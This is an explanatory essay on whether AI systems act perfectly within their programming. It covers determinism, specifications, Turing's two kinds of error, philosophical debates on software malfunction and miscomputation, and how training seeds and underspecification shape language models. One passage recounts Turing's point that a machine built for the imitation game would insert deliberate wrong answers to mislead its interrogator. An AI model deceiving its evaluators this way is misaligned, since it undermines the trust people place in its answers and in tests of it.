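# Do AI systems act perfectly within their programming? Determinism, random error and what it means to say a system never errs

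## What the claim says, and three things "never errs" can mean

Many people believe that a computer does only what its programmers told it to do, and therefore that it always gives the same output for the same input and never makes a mistake of its own. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), including the language models behind chatbots. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a mistake. A machine can give the same wrong answer every time, and it can follow its instructions exactly and still fail at the job it is meant to do.

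The everyday version of the claim appears in BBC Science Focus' *Can computers make mistakes?*, a short answer to a reader's question. It says that computers do not make mistakes "as such", although they can make errors. For example, a laptop that crashes has entered a condition in which it fails to run its code effectively. The article attributes any mistake to the person who wrote bad code or built faulty hardware, or perhaps to a user who asked for something outside the machine's normal range. This is mostly an answer about blame, since it moves the fault from the machine to a person without changing the fact that the laptop crashed.

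Cook (2016), in *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, extends the claim to AI: "Computers do what we tell them to do. Period." Cook's example is a one-line program that prints the product of 24 and 7. Nobody typed 168 into the program, but the programmer indirectly told the computer to print it. Cook argues that AI makes the instructions more indirect but adds no magic. Cook once attended a presentation where software vendors boasted that their program had "discovered" the equation of motion of a pendulum, but the program had instructions to find the best fit to the data from a set of functions that included sines and cosines.

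None of this rules out a wrong result. If the programmer had typed 24 times 6 by accident, the computer would have printed 144, and Cook's sentence would still be true. Mao and Acosta-Perez's *The Myths of AI* lists "AI Doesn't Make Mistakes" among common misconceptions and traces it to the belief that AI systems are purely quantitative and objective. Its counterexamples include chatbots that write grammatical but illogical statements and self-driving cars that stop abruptly for harmless shadows. Cook need not disagree, since these examples concern whether a machine's behaviour is any good and Cook is describing where that behaviour comes from.

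### Programs, specifications and determinism

A program is a list of instructions in a form that a machine can carry out. Turing (1950) described a digital computer as having three parts: a store, an executive unit and a control. The store holds the data and the instructions, and the executive unit performs single operations, such as adding two numbers. Some instructions make the next step depend on what the store contains. For example, an instruction can tell the machine to go to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 holds 0, and otherwise to carry straight on. The control ensures that the machine follows the instructions correctly and in the right order, and Turing wrote that it "is so constructed that this necessarily happens". The everyday claim that AI systems act perfectly within their programming rests largely on that assumption.

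A specification states what a system should do, and people can judge the system's behaviour against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that filters out calls from call centres. The users' intention is to stop annoying calls. The specification turns this into requirements: the app must keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming call against it and block any match. Programmers then choose a procedure and write it as code, other software translates the code into machine operations, and a processor carries them out.

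Something can go wrong between any two of these layers. The code may depart from the specification, or the specification may miss what the users wanted. An app that meets every requirement above will still let through calls from a call centre that changed its number yesterday. Unlike a description, a specification has authority over the system, so when the two differ, the system has to change. People sometimes revise the specification too, for instance when they find it never captured what the users meant.

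A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input, the internal state and the conditions of execution are the same. Black (2004) points out in *deterministic algorithm*, a dictionary entry for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the internal state matters. For a program that keeps information from one use to the next, "the input" means everything it has received since it started. A counter that shows 1 at the first press of a button and 2 at the second is deterministic, even though the same action gives different numbers.

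Turing's example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one each second, unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. Anyone who knows the wheel's current position and what the lever will do can work out every later state of the lamp. Turing added that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously. A switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, though for most purposes people can ignore them.

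A system whose output looks random may still be deterministic. NIST describes a *pseudorandom number generator* as a deterministic process that takes an input, called the seed, and produces a sequence of values that passes statistical tests for randomness. Running it again with the same seed gives the same sequence, while a different seed gives a different one. Turing noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a truly random element, because a designer can get a similar effect by making the machine's choices depend on the digits of pi.

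### How a language model works

A language model combines ordinary program code with a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input into output. An automatic process called training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's score on examples or tasks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that humans do not directly program models like the company's Claude, and that the developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. A language model's "programming" can therefore mean either the code that people wrote or the weights that training produced.

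Running a trained model to get an output is called inference, and the weights stay fixed throughout. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It does this through a long series of multiplications, additions and similar operations on the weights and the text so far. A further calculation turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, sometimes using a pseudo-random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process to pick the next one.

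Hydari and Iqbal note that the whole calculation up to the choice of the token is deterministic if the tokens, the weights and the numerical conditions are the same. They also warn that determinism "is not the same thing as quality". Software that always takes the most probable next token can produce repetitive text, and will produce the same text again under the same conditions.

### Three readings of "never errs"

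Someone who says that a machine never errs may mean that it always gives the same output for the same input, that it executes its instructions exactly, or that it always serves its purpose. A thermostat can show how these differ.

Suppose a family leaves a house empty for the winter and wants the heating to come on before the pipes can freeze. A sensible threshold is 5°C, but the programmer types −5. The program reads the temperature beside the pipes once a minute, switches the heating on if the reading is below −5, and otherwise switches it off. One night the temperature falls to −3 and stays there. Since −3 is not below −5, the heating stays off, and the pipes freeze.

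The thermostat does the same thing on every night at −3, and so does every other thermostat that runs the same program. It also executes each instruction exactly as written, with no fault in its circuits. But its purpose was to keep the pipes from freezing, and it fails to do that on every such night.

Purpose is the hardest of these standards to pin down, because it can differ from the written specification. If the specification gives 5 and the program has −5, a tester who compares the two will find the fault. But if the specification itself gives −5, because somebody copied it from a warehouse that had no plumbing, the program is correct by its specification and the pipes still freeze. The Stanford Encyclopedia article says that a specification can itself be wrong about what people intended, and that verifying this would require access to the mental states of the people involved. A family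 can say what it wants from a thermostat, but the purpose of a general chatbot is harder to state.

The properties can also occur in other combinations. A thermostat might have the right threshold but wait a random time, between one and five minutes, before each reading. It would hardly ever switch the heating at the same moments on two similar nights, yet it would follow its instructions exactly and keep the pipes warm. A thermostat with a worn switch stuck in the "on" position departs from its program in the same way every night. It still protects the pipes, but it raises the family's heating bill.

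Researchers who test AI systems have had to make the same separation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They ran each task several times and measured the share of runs that succeeded, *p*. Their score for outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on every run and 0 if it succeeds on half of them. It also scores 1 if it fails on every run, because (0 − 1)² is 1.

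By this measure the faulty thermostat, on nights at −3, is perfectly consistent, while an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. This makes sense because the measure deliberately leaves out accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do that with the second.

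Consistency in this sense is also a weaker requirement than determinism. Two runs may use different words, or different tools in a different order, and both succeed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score the sequence of actions and the use of resources separately from the outcome.

### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing discussed the claim as an objection to the idea that machines could think. Making mistakes was one of the things machines supposedly could not do. Turing thought this a curious complaint and was tempted to ask whether machines were any the worse for it.

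A more sympathetic version of the objection used Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. It claimed that the interrogator could expose the machine with a few arithmetic problems, because of its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would not be built to answer correctly, and would introduce mistakes designed to confuse the interrogator. A false answer is therefore not always a failure, since this machine would produce wrong sums by executing its program exactly, and those sums would serve the program's purpose.

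Turing suspected that the objection rested on a confusion between two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave in a way its designers didn't intend. An error of conclusion is possible only when people attach meaning to the machine's output, for example by reading it as equations or English sentences. A machine that types a false statement has made an error of conclusion, even if every part of it works.

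Turing remarked that philosophers like to ignore errors of functioning, so they discuss "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions that by definition cannot commit such errors. In this sense he granted that "machines can never make mistakes". Some philosophers defend a related view of software, on which a program cannot malfunction in the way a worn part can. But Turing's concession applies only to abstract machines and doesn't rule out errors of conclusion. A machine in perfect order could still make such errors; it might do nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly.

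Turing's less perverse example was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, inferring general rules from particular cases. Turing wrote that we must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results. A trained model closely resembles this machine, since its weights come from examples and people then use it on cases outside those examples. Later in the same paper, Turing wrote that the processes machines learn "do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result".

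The thermostat does not quite fit Turing's wording, because it switches the heating but makes no statements. If it had a green light labelled "pipes protected" that was lit whenever the program was running, it would commit an error of conclusion on every night at −3. The Stanford Encyclopedia article restates the distinction more broadly, so that errors of conclusion include cases where a machine correctly carries out a program that matches its specification, but the specification fails to express what the users required. The thermostat with the warehouse's threshold is such a case even without the light.

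An error of functioning disproves the claim that the machine executes its instructions exactly, and an error of conclusion, in the broader sense, disproves the claim that it does what it is for. We can't infer from either error whether the machine repeats itself. A stuck switch and a wrong threshold can each produce the same bad result every night, while a loose wire may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. "It never errs" may therefore be true of a machine in one sense and false in another, even on the same night.

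## The view that a program cannot err

Turing accepted that machines never make mistakes, but only for abstract machines, which have no physical parts to fail. Some philosophers and engineers say something similar about real software. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) presents the view that, in theory, software cannot break. On this view, software does not wear out, so a program that works today should keep working as long as its hardware stays intact. If a bug turns up years later, it was in the original design or implementation all along.

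People who hold this view accept that software contributes to disasters, but they claim that whenever a program does something terrible, either hardware broke or somebody designed the program badly.

### Failures happen, but design errors are there from the start

Safety engineers have a practical reason to talk this way. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a blog article, takes the idea from system-theoretic accident analysis, an approach that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The article defines a failure as an event after which a component no longer does what its designers built it to do. A fan blade that snaps off has failed, and so has a memory chip that holds the wrong value after a cosmic ray hits it. A design error involves no such event, because the flaw is there from the first minute of use, even if nobody notices it for years.

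The article applies this to ten well-known cases. One is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. An operator who typed fast enough could accidentally switch on a high-power beam, and anyone could repeat this by typing the same way. Another is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one module gave its results in pound-seconds and the rest of the system read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the system treated every push as less than a quarter of its real size. The module never went from working to broken. The article also includes a language model that listed the same accident twice when asked for ten, and calls this a fault of the model's architecture.

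The distinction affects how engineers protect a system. In the article's example, a database has a 20% chance of going down in a given year: 16% from its computer, power supply and network, and 4% from its software filling the disk with logs. An engineer who treats all of these as random failures might add a backup and multiply the chances, getting 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one double failure every 25 years. But the backup runs the same software and may receive the same faulty commands. If it always fills its disk when the main database does, the chance that both go down is about 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.16² ≈ 0.065, or roughly once every 15 years.

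A spare copy protects against a broken fan but does little against a design error, because the spare has the same error. However, engineers can identify and avoid whatever triggers a design error, which they can't do with cosmic rays. Entropic Thoughts describes trouble between the two databases as a greater concern. If they lose contact, each may start accepting changes as though it were the main one, and their records will then disagree even though neither has failed.

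This is good engineering advice, but the slogan depends on a broad sense of "designed". The article calls the Therac-25's fault an "emergent feature" of the design, meaning that it comes from how the parts interact and not from any single part. The machine did what it was designed to do only in the sense that its makers had built it in a way that allowed fast typing to produce an overdose, which nobody intended.

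### Why one copy is never worse than another

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) gives a more careful argument for the view. It begins with the difference between types and tokens in ordinary artefacts. A camera model is a type, and the individual cameras people own are its tokens.

A token dysfunctions, in their terms, if it does its job less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of tokens of that type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the engine but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. Other motors of the same model do better, so this one dysfunctions. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if other guns of its model miss just as often.

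An artefact misfunctions if it can do its job but also has avoidable, harmful side effects. Some film cameras, for instance, took good pictures but overheated when switched on. A whole type can misfunction too. One model of gas oven lacked an adequate heat shield and tended to scorch the kitchen floor, so its manufacturer had to recall the model rather than repair a few bad ovens. Floridi and colleagues do not count a petrol car's pollution as misfunction, since an engine that burns petrol cannot avoid polluting. They add that people may judge this differently once clean vehicles are widely available at a similar cost.

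They then turn to software, where a token is a particular copy, such as the Skype file on one person's computer, and the type is the compiled program that the copies share. Their example is a short program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. The program returns 1 if its input is 0; otherwise it multiplies the input by the factorial of the number one below it. Given 3, it works down to 0, then calculates the factorials of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, getting 1, 1, 2 and 6.

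As with the call-blocking app, something can go wrong at any step between the specification and the running program. For instance, a programmer might use addition where the procedure needs multiplication. The program would then return 7 for an input of 3, because it would work out 1, then 1 + 1, then 2 + 2, then 3 + 4.

On Floridi and colleagues' view, a copy of this program has not malfunctioned when it prints 7. They discuss a similar program, which someone meant to calculate *x* × *y* but wrote as *x* + *y*. They argue that, strictly, the standard for judging its copies is *x* + *y*, because that is the function the code specifies. All the copies compute that sum with equal reliability. If one copy behaves worse, perhaps because of a scratch on the disc that holds it, the fault is in the hardware. Since dysfunction means doing worse than other tokens of the same type, a copy of a program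 cannot dysfunction.

One objection is that other software can make a correct program fail. A compiler translates code for the machine, and a bug in it can turn correct code into incorrect instructions, even on perfect hardware. Floridi and colleagues reply that the compiler is also software, so the same argument applies to it. The compiler followed its own code, and whoever wrote that code made the error.

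Floridi and colleagues treat side effects in the same way. In 2008 the makers of the online game EVE Online released an update that used a file called boot.ini. Windows needed a file of the same name to start, and after the update several thousand computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues trace this to the design of the update and hold that no copy of it misfunctioned, because there were no copies without the problem to compare it with.

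Floridi and colleagues do allow that a type of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another type. Suppose that one word processor restarts whenever a user types some English, switches to a language written from right to left and indents the text, and that a rival with the same functions doesn't. The first program then misfunctions in a loose sense. If there were no rival, they say, it could still be compared with a program without the fault that could exist in principle. But they doubt that even this is a genuine malfunction, because the trouble always results from an error of design or specification.

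Much of this follows from defining dysfunction as doing worse than other artefacts of the same type. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so under that definition no copy can dysfunction on sound hardware, however bad the program is. Floridi and colleagues begin with a looser definition, on which a thing dysfunctions if it doesn't do what it is supposed to. The program that prints 7 does dysfunction by this looser definition, if "supposed to" refers to what its makers wanted rather than what they wrote.

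They also recognise that something can avoid dysfunction without working well. If a whole model of ballpoint pen writes badly on most kinds of paper, they would not say the individual pens dysfunction, because each does as well as anyone can expect of that model. But they would also hesitate to say the pens function properly. The same applies to the factorial program that adds.

### Complete control and self-containedness

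De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, point out that the claim that every fault comes from hardware or design would make software engineers responsible for more than the makers of other artefacts. They argue that the claim assumes both that software is a self-contained unit ("self-containedness") and that the engineer controls everything the machine does through the software ("complete control").

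Complete control was once a reasonable assumption for some machines. Leveson told The Atlantic (2017) that engineers used to be able to think through every state a system could get into. The electromechanical equipment that controlled trains at railway crossings had so few configurations that a few sheets of paper could describe them all, and engineers could run real trains to test each one. de Haas and Houkes argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault.

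Complexity is a good reason not to blame an engineer for missing a fault, but it doesn't show that the fault wasn't a design error. A fault that nobody could have found may still have been in the code from the beginning. Floridi and colleagues could therefore accept the point about complexity and keep their classification, though they would have to say less about who deserves blame.

The objection that programs are not self-contained is harder to answer. A program runs alongside an operating system, other programs and settings that its developers did not choose and that can change after they finish it. De Haas and Houkes conclude that a digital product's performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. If a program works on one computer but not on another, differences in the surrounding software may be the reason.

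Floridi and colleagues blame the designers of the EVE Online update for choosing a file name that Windows already used. On de Haas and Houkes's reading, Windows also contributed, because it let the update delete a file that the computer needed. The same update would have done much less harm on a system that blocked the deletion.

Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, reply that this only moves some of the responsibility to other engineers, those who wrote Windows. Primiero helped to write the argument he is defending, but the reply has some merit. If Windows should have refused the request, then Windows had a design error, and the original classification still holds. Buda and colleagues nevertheless agree that complete control and self-containedness are untenable, and say that giving them up may not be enough.

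The reply works less well if neither group of engineers did anything unreasonable. It may be sensible for an operating system to let an owner-approved update delete files and for a game to have a file called boot.ini, but the combination may still be a disaster. Nobody designed the whole system, which weakens the case for calling this a design error of the whole system. In a short summary of *Can't software malfunction?* (2025), de Haas says that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

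### Does a design error count as a miscomputation?

Philosophers call a computation that goes wrong a "miscomputation", but they disagree about which cases count. Fresco and Primiero, two of the three philosophers who made the argument about malfunctioning software, had published a classification of miscomputations in 2013. It extends Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion, and it includes design errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Buda and colleagues both summarise it. The classification has four kinds of miscomputation, which the factorial program can illustrate.

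| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The requirements or the design are inconsistent | The specification says that the factorial of 0 is 1, and also that every integer's factorial is that integer times the factorial of the one below, which would make the factorial of 0 equal to 0 |
| Failure | One stage of the work does not meet the requirements of the stage before | The procedure adds where it should multiply |
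| Slip | The code breaks a rule of the programming language | A bracket is missing, or the program uses a variable that has no value yet |
| Operational malfunction | Hardware breaks while the program is running | A memory chip changes a stored digit |

Mistakes and failures can happen at several stages, from the first statement of what the customer wants to the layout of the circuits. Buda and colleagues consider slips the least interesting kind of error, because modern programming tools usually catch them before anyone runs the program.

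Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, would remove all four kinds from the list. Dewhurst uses Gualtiero Piccinini's theory that a physical computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform digits according to a rule. Piccinini thinks any good theory of computation must explain how a computer can miscompute, but Dewhurst thinks this is unnecessary because nothing ever miscomputes.

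Design errors are the easier case for this view to explain. A machine has no access to its designer's intentions and can only respond to the program and input that people give it. If the program is wrong, the programmer made the error, and if a user types a meaningless command, the user did. Even a machine wired incorrectly at the factory will compute according to its actual structure, if it computes at all.

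Broken hardware seems a clearer case of computing wrongly, and Dewhurst had earlier accepted it as one. A machine that catches fire has stopped computing, but a broken machine can also keep running and give the wrong answer. Dewhurst's example is a logic gate, a small component that takes two inputs and gives one output. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

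Imagine a gate that adds its two input voltages and switches on if the total is above a threshold. Each input is either 0 volts or 1 volt, and the threshold is 1.5 volts, so the gate switches on only when both inputs are on, which makes it an AND gate. Over the years the gate deteriorates and the threshold falls to 0.5 volts. Now a single input is enough to switch it on, and it has become an OR gate. Most people would say that it computes AND wrongly, but Dewhurst says that it computes OR correctly, because a component can only follow the rule that its physical structure embodies, and that structure has changed.

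Dewhurst accepts that the gate is broken and should be replaced, but holds that the malfunction is physical, not computational. Dewhurst doesn't want to ban the word "miscomputation" from ordinary conversation, but worries that it groups together problems that have little in common, since fixing a programming error is very different from fixing a manufacturing defect.

Tucker, in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, separates what a system is supposed to compute from what it actually computes. As Dewhurst describes the position, miscomputation is a mismatch between the two. The worn gate is a straightforward example, since it is supposed to compute AND but actually computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually mean by miscomputation, but would reserve the word "computation" for what the system actually does. Dewhurst also concedes that the argument might not hold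 if, as a rival theory claims, a computer must represent something to compute. A hardware fault that made the computer misrepresent its surroundings might then count as a miscomputation.

The two sides agree about everything that happens to the gate and disagree about how to describe it. Dewhurst's description cannot show that a particular machine is dependable. If whatever a machine does counts as following its rule, then a new gate, a worn gate and a damaged gate all follow their rules as long as they still produce an output. The claim that a machine carries out its instructions exactly is worth testing only if people can say what the instructions are without first looking at what the machine did, as engineers do when they measure hardware faults.

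### Which program is the machine following?

In sections 193 and 194 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein raised an older difficulty about how to say what a machine's instructions are. People often use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol for a particular way of moving. When they look at a drawing of two gears, every future movement seems to be already there. If one gear turns clockwise, the other must turn anticlockwise. But real gears can bend, break off or melt, and Wittgenstein's point is that people tend to forget this when they talk about what the machine must do. The necessity belongs to the drawing and the way they use it, and a piece of metal might not move as drawn.

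Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he imagines a sceptic who asks what makes it true that someone has always meant addition by "plus". The person might have meant "quus", a made-up operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If the person has never added numbers that large, all their past answers fit both operations. Someone might reply that building a machine that adds could settle the matter.

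Kripke answers that this depends on what "machine" means. If it means an abstract program, the sceptic can ask how to interpret the program, just as the sceptic asked about "plus". If it means a physical object, there are two problems. The object is finite, so it can only handle numbers up to some size, and its behaviour fits any operation that agrees with addition up to that size. It can also break down. An adding machine may give a wrong total when a wire melts, but calling the total wrong requires already knowing that the machine was meant to add. Another designer could have intended the wire to melt, and that designer's machine would be working perfectly.

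Suppose a logic gate behaves as an AND gate for a million operations and then as an OR gate. Its builder may have wanted an AND gate, which then wore out. Or the builder may have wanted a component that would switch from AND to OR after a million operations, perhaps as a crude counter. The gate behaves the same way in both cases, but it malfunctions only in the first.

Even when a gate is in good condition, its physical properties don't determine which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia article notes that the same physical device can be read as an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, a gate might give a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, it computes AND. If people agree on the reverse, it gives 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR.

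Philosophers have suggested several ways to settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes the philosopher Raymond Turner's account, in which an abstract specification determines what a physical process is meant to compute. On this account the worn gate is at fault, because it was specified as an AND gate. On Dewhurst's account, the physical structure determines the rule, so the gate is never at fault.

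In practice, people usually have more evidence than Kripke's sceptic allows. They have the source code, the manual, the designers' records and other machines of the same model, and an engineer who finds one gate in a million behaving as OR will soon conclude that it is faulty. But all of this evidence comes from outside the machine. Someone who says that a computer acted perfectly within its programming is comparing its behaviour with the designer's intention, the written code or the circuits as they are today, and the result depends on which they choose.

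The view that a program cannot err is most useful for finding the source of a fault. If one computer in a thousand gives a wrong answer and the others, with the same software and settings, do not, the hardware is the first thing to check. If all thousand give the same wrong answer, replacing the hardware won't help, and somebody has to correct the program or the specification. But the view gives no reason to expect the answer to be right. The factorial program that adds instead of multiplying will return 7 for an input of 3 on every working computer, and none of its copies has malfunctioned by the definitions of Floridi and colleagues.

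## The view that a trained model has no program to follow perfectly

If the factorial program returns 7, a programmer can find the plus sign in its code and replace it. Correcting a trained model is harder. If a language model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, no programmer wrote a line containing that mistake. It comes from the combined effect of a huge number of weights, which an engineer reading through them would see only as numbers.

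So it isn't obvious what "its programming" means for such a system. It could mean the training code, which engineers wrote to adjust the weights. It could mean the weights, which determine what the model does. Or it could mean instructions in ordinary language, such as a prompt (the text a user or developer gives the model) or the rules some developers publish for their models, like OpenAI's Model Spec.

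### A function that nobody wrote down

Buda and colleagues argue that a trained model has no functional specification of its own. They divide a learning system into the training examples, the software that does the training, and the resulting model. The training software is ordinary software, and people can make ordinary mistakes with it, such as forgetting to set how many examples it should process at a time, so that it uses an unsuitable default. The examples can also be inconsistent or incomplete. Buda and colleagues count all of these problems as design errors of the system as a whole.

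The call-blocking app's requirements were written before its code. To train a model, engineers instead supply examples, and an automatic process finds a function that fits them. Buda and colleagues compare this to an automated version of the stage at which software engineers work out what a customer requires. If the model has a specification at all, training produced it, so nobody can use it as an earlier standard to check the model against.

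They therefore add two kinds of error to the older list. A prediction error is a mismatch between the model's output and the true answer. A justification error is a right answer reached for a bad reason. Their example of a justification error is a model trained to tell wolves from dogs. The wolves in the training photographs often stood in snow, and a technique that shows which parts of an image influence the output revealed that the model relied on the background. It could label a wolf in snow correctly, with no broken hardware and no mistake in the code, and most people would still say something had gone wrong.

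A system can avoid one of the two kinds of error by making the other. Buda and colleagues imagine a system that learns to classify faces as male or female from pictures of men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. If it labels a man with feminine features as female, it follows the pattern in its examples but gets the answer wrong, whereas the correct label has little support in those examples.

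Buda and colleagues also hold that prediction errors are inevitable. One of their reasons is the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all classification methods do equally well on new inputs when averaged over every possible dataset. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because most possible datasets contain no useful pattern and nobody needs a model to work on them. Their better reason is that a model can't observe everything that affects the true answer. They write that answer as *Y* = *F*(*X*) + ε, where *X* is what the model receives, *F* is the underlying pattern and ε is the effect of everything the model can't observe. Suppose two patients have identical scans and only one later falls ill. A model that sees only the scans and gives one answer per scan will be wrong about one of the patients, however good its training.

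Developers routinely specify how well a trained model should perform. A hospital, for example, can require a model to find 95% of tumours. But that target doesn't determine what the model should do with any particular scan, while the blacklist rule determines what the app should do with every call. Buda and colleagues are right if they mean that nobody has written down the function the model should compute. People still have a purpose for the model, and usually a list of correct answers for some cases, which is why they can call a prediction wrong.

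### The reply that the weights are the program

A defender of the everyday claim could accept all this and answer that the weights are the program. Together with a fairly short piece of inference code, they determine the probability of every possible next token. The processor multiplies and adds exactly as they specify, apart from hardware faults and small differences in rounding. On this view, the weights are a program even though an automatic process produced them, just as the machine code a compiler produces is a program.

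Floridi and colleagues' argument about malfunctioning software supports this reply, because they judge copies of a program by what its code specifies. By the same reasoning, if a model's weights lead to "Sydney", every copy that prints "Sydney" is working properly.

This correctly describes how the machine runs, since a language model that gives a false answer has usually still followed its weights. But the comparison with a compiler is misleading. A tester can check a compiler's translation against the code somebody wrote, but has no original to check a particular weight against, because the weights are not a translation of anything.

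The reply is also too broad. Before training, a model usually has random weights. A language model in that state produces gibberish, but the processor executes those weights as exactly as it does the weights after every later step of training, including the last. If exact execution of the weights is enough for a model to act perfectly within its programming, then the untrained model does so too.

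It is also a stretch to say that people told the model to do what its weights make it do, because nobody chose those weights. Cook would presumably answer that people gave the instructions indirectly, through the training code and the examples. But training can end in many different sets of weights, while the multiplication in Cook's one-line program has only one correct product.

### What the training code leaves open

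A very small model can show this. Suppose the thermostat in the empty house has two sensors beside the pipes and estimates the temperature as *a* × (first reading) + *b* × (second reading). Training adjusts the weights *a* and *b* until the estimates match a reliable thermometer. In all the training examples, both sensors work and agree with the thermometer, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives perfect estimates on those examples.

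The final pair of weights depends on the starting pair. A common training rule changes each weight at every step by −η × (estimate − true temperature) × (that sensor's reading), where η is a small number that sets the step size. Because the two readings are always equal, *a* and *b* change by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.2 and 0, they finish at 0.6 and 0.4. If they start at 0 and 0.8, they finish at 0.1 and 0.9.

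No test with two working sensors can distinguish these models. But suppose the second sensor breaks and reads 0 when the pipes are at 20°C. One model estimates 12°C and the other 2°C. If the heating is set to come on below 5°C, only the second model will switch it on. Both models came from the same code and the same examples, neither of which covered broken sensors, so the difference between their estimates comes from their starting weights.

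Real networks have far more weights, and chance enters their training in several places. Software usually draws the initial weights at random. It then shuffles the examples and feeds them to the model in small batches. Each batch shifts the weights a little, so the order affects the result. Some training methods also use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units at each step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Processors that add many rounded numbers in parallel may also add them in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the last digits of the total.

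| Source of chance | What varies | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The numbers from which training starts | Yes |
| Order of the data | Which examples the model receives together, and when | Yes |
| Dropout | Which internal units the software switches off at each step | Yes |
| Numerical differences | The last digits of some calculations | No; engineers must also make the hardware and software calculate in a fixed order |

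A seed fixes the sources of randomness that depend on a pseudorandom number generator, as long as the software draws its numbers in the same way each time. Changing the seed can do more than reorder the training data. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with software that shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of fixed length. A different seed puts different documents next to each other and so produces different sequences.

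With a fixed seed and strict control of the calculations, training can be deterministic, so defenders of the everyday claim could say that the seed is one more instruction. But the seed selects one outcome among many, and an engineer who types 42 instead of 43 has no idea how that will change the finished model.

### What happens when researchers train the same model again

To measure how much chance matters in practice, researchers train a model repeatedly and change only the seed, or only one source of chance. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) isolated the sources one at a time in neural networks and found that each made the finished models vary by a similar amount. Even changing a single bit of an initial weight, the smallest possible change, led to very different final weights. Training amplifies small differences, so rounding,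 which a seed doesn't control, can matter too.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave reasons to doubt that models with different weights behave alike. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test examples from the same source as the training data. In one experiment, models trained with different seeds to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina did about equally well on the usual test, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

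Jordan (2023) defended the opposite view, that variance between training runs is inevitable and mostly harmless. Suppose two runs of an image classifier get 9,420 and 9,390 images right out of 10,000. Jordan found that such advantages largely disappear on fresh images from the same source, which means the first run's higher score was mostly luck with that particular test.

Jordan's argument for inevitability starts from the observation that many runs, taken together, are well calibrated. This means that if 70% of the runs label certain images as cats, about 70% of those images do show cats. The runs can only be calibrated in this way if some of them disagree about individual images. If every run gave the same answer, their combined answers would amount to complete certainty, even about ambiguous images.

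Newer work on language models supports Jordan on average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. All fifty runs used the same code, settings and collection of text, and lasted 143,000 steps. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size, where the training error shot up and performance dropped. The statistics of the weights in these two runs began to look unusual well before their scores fell, but the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

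The variation may shrink further as models grow. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares three training seeds for models that learned from random selections of two large text collections. At 1.34 billion weights, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.56 points for one collection and 0.41 for the other. At 3.33 billion weights, it was 0.03 and 0.09. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the drop is large. Chance still had some effect through the choice of documents, since drawing a different random selection from the collection with a deviation of 0.09 gave a deviation of 0.45.

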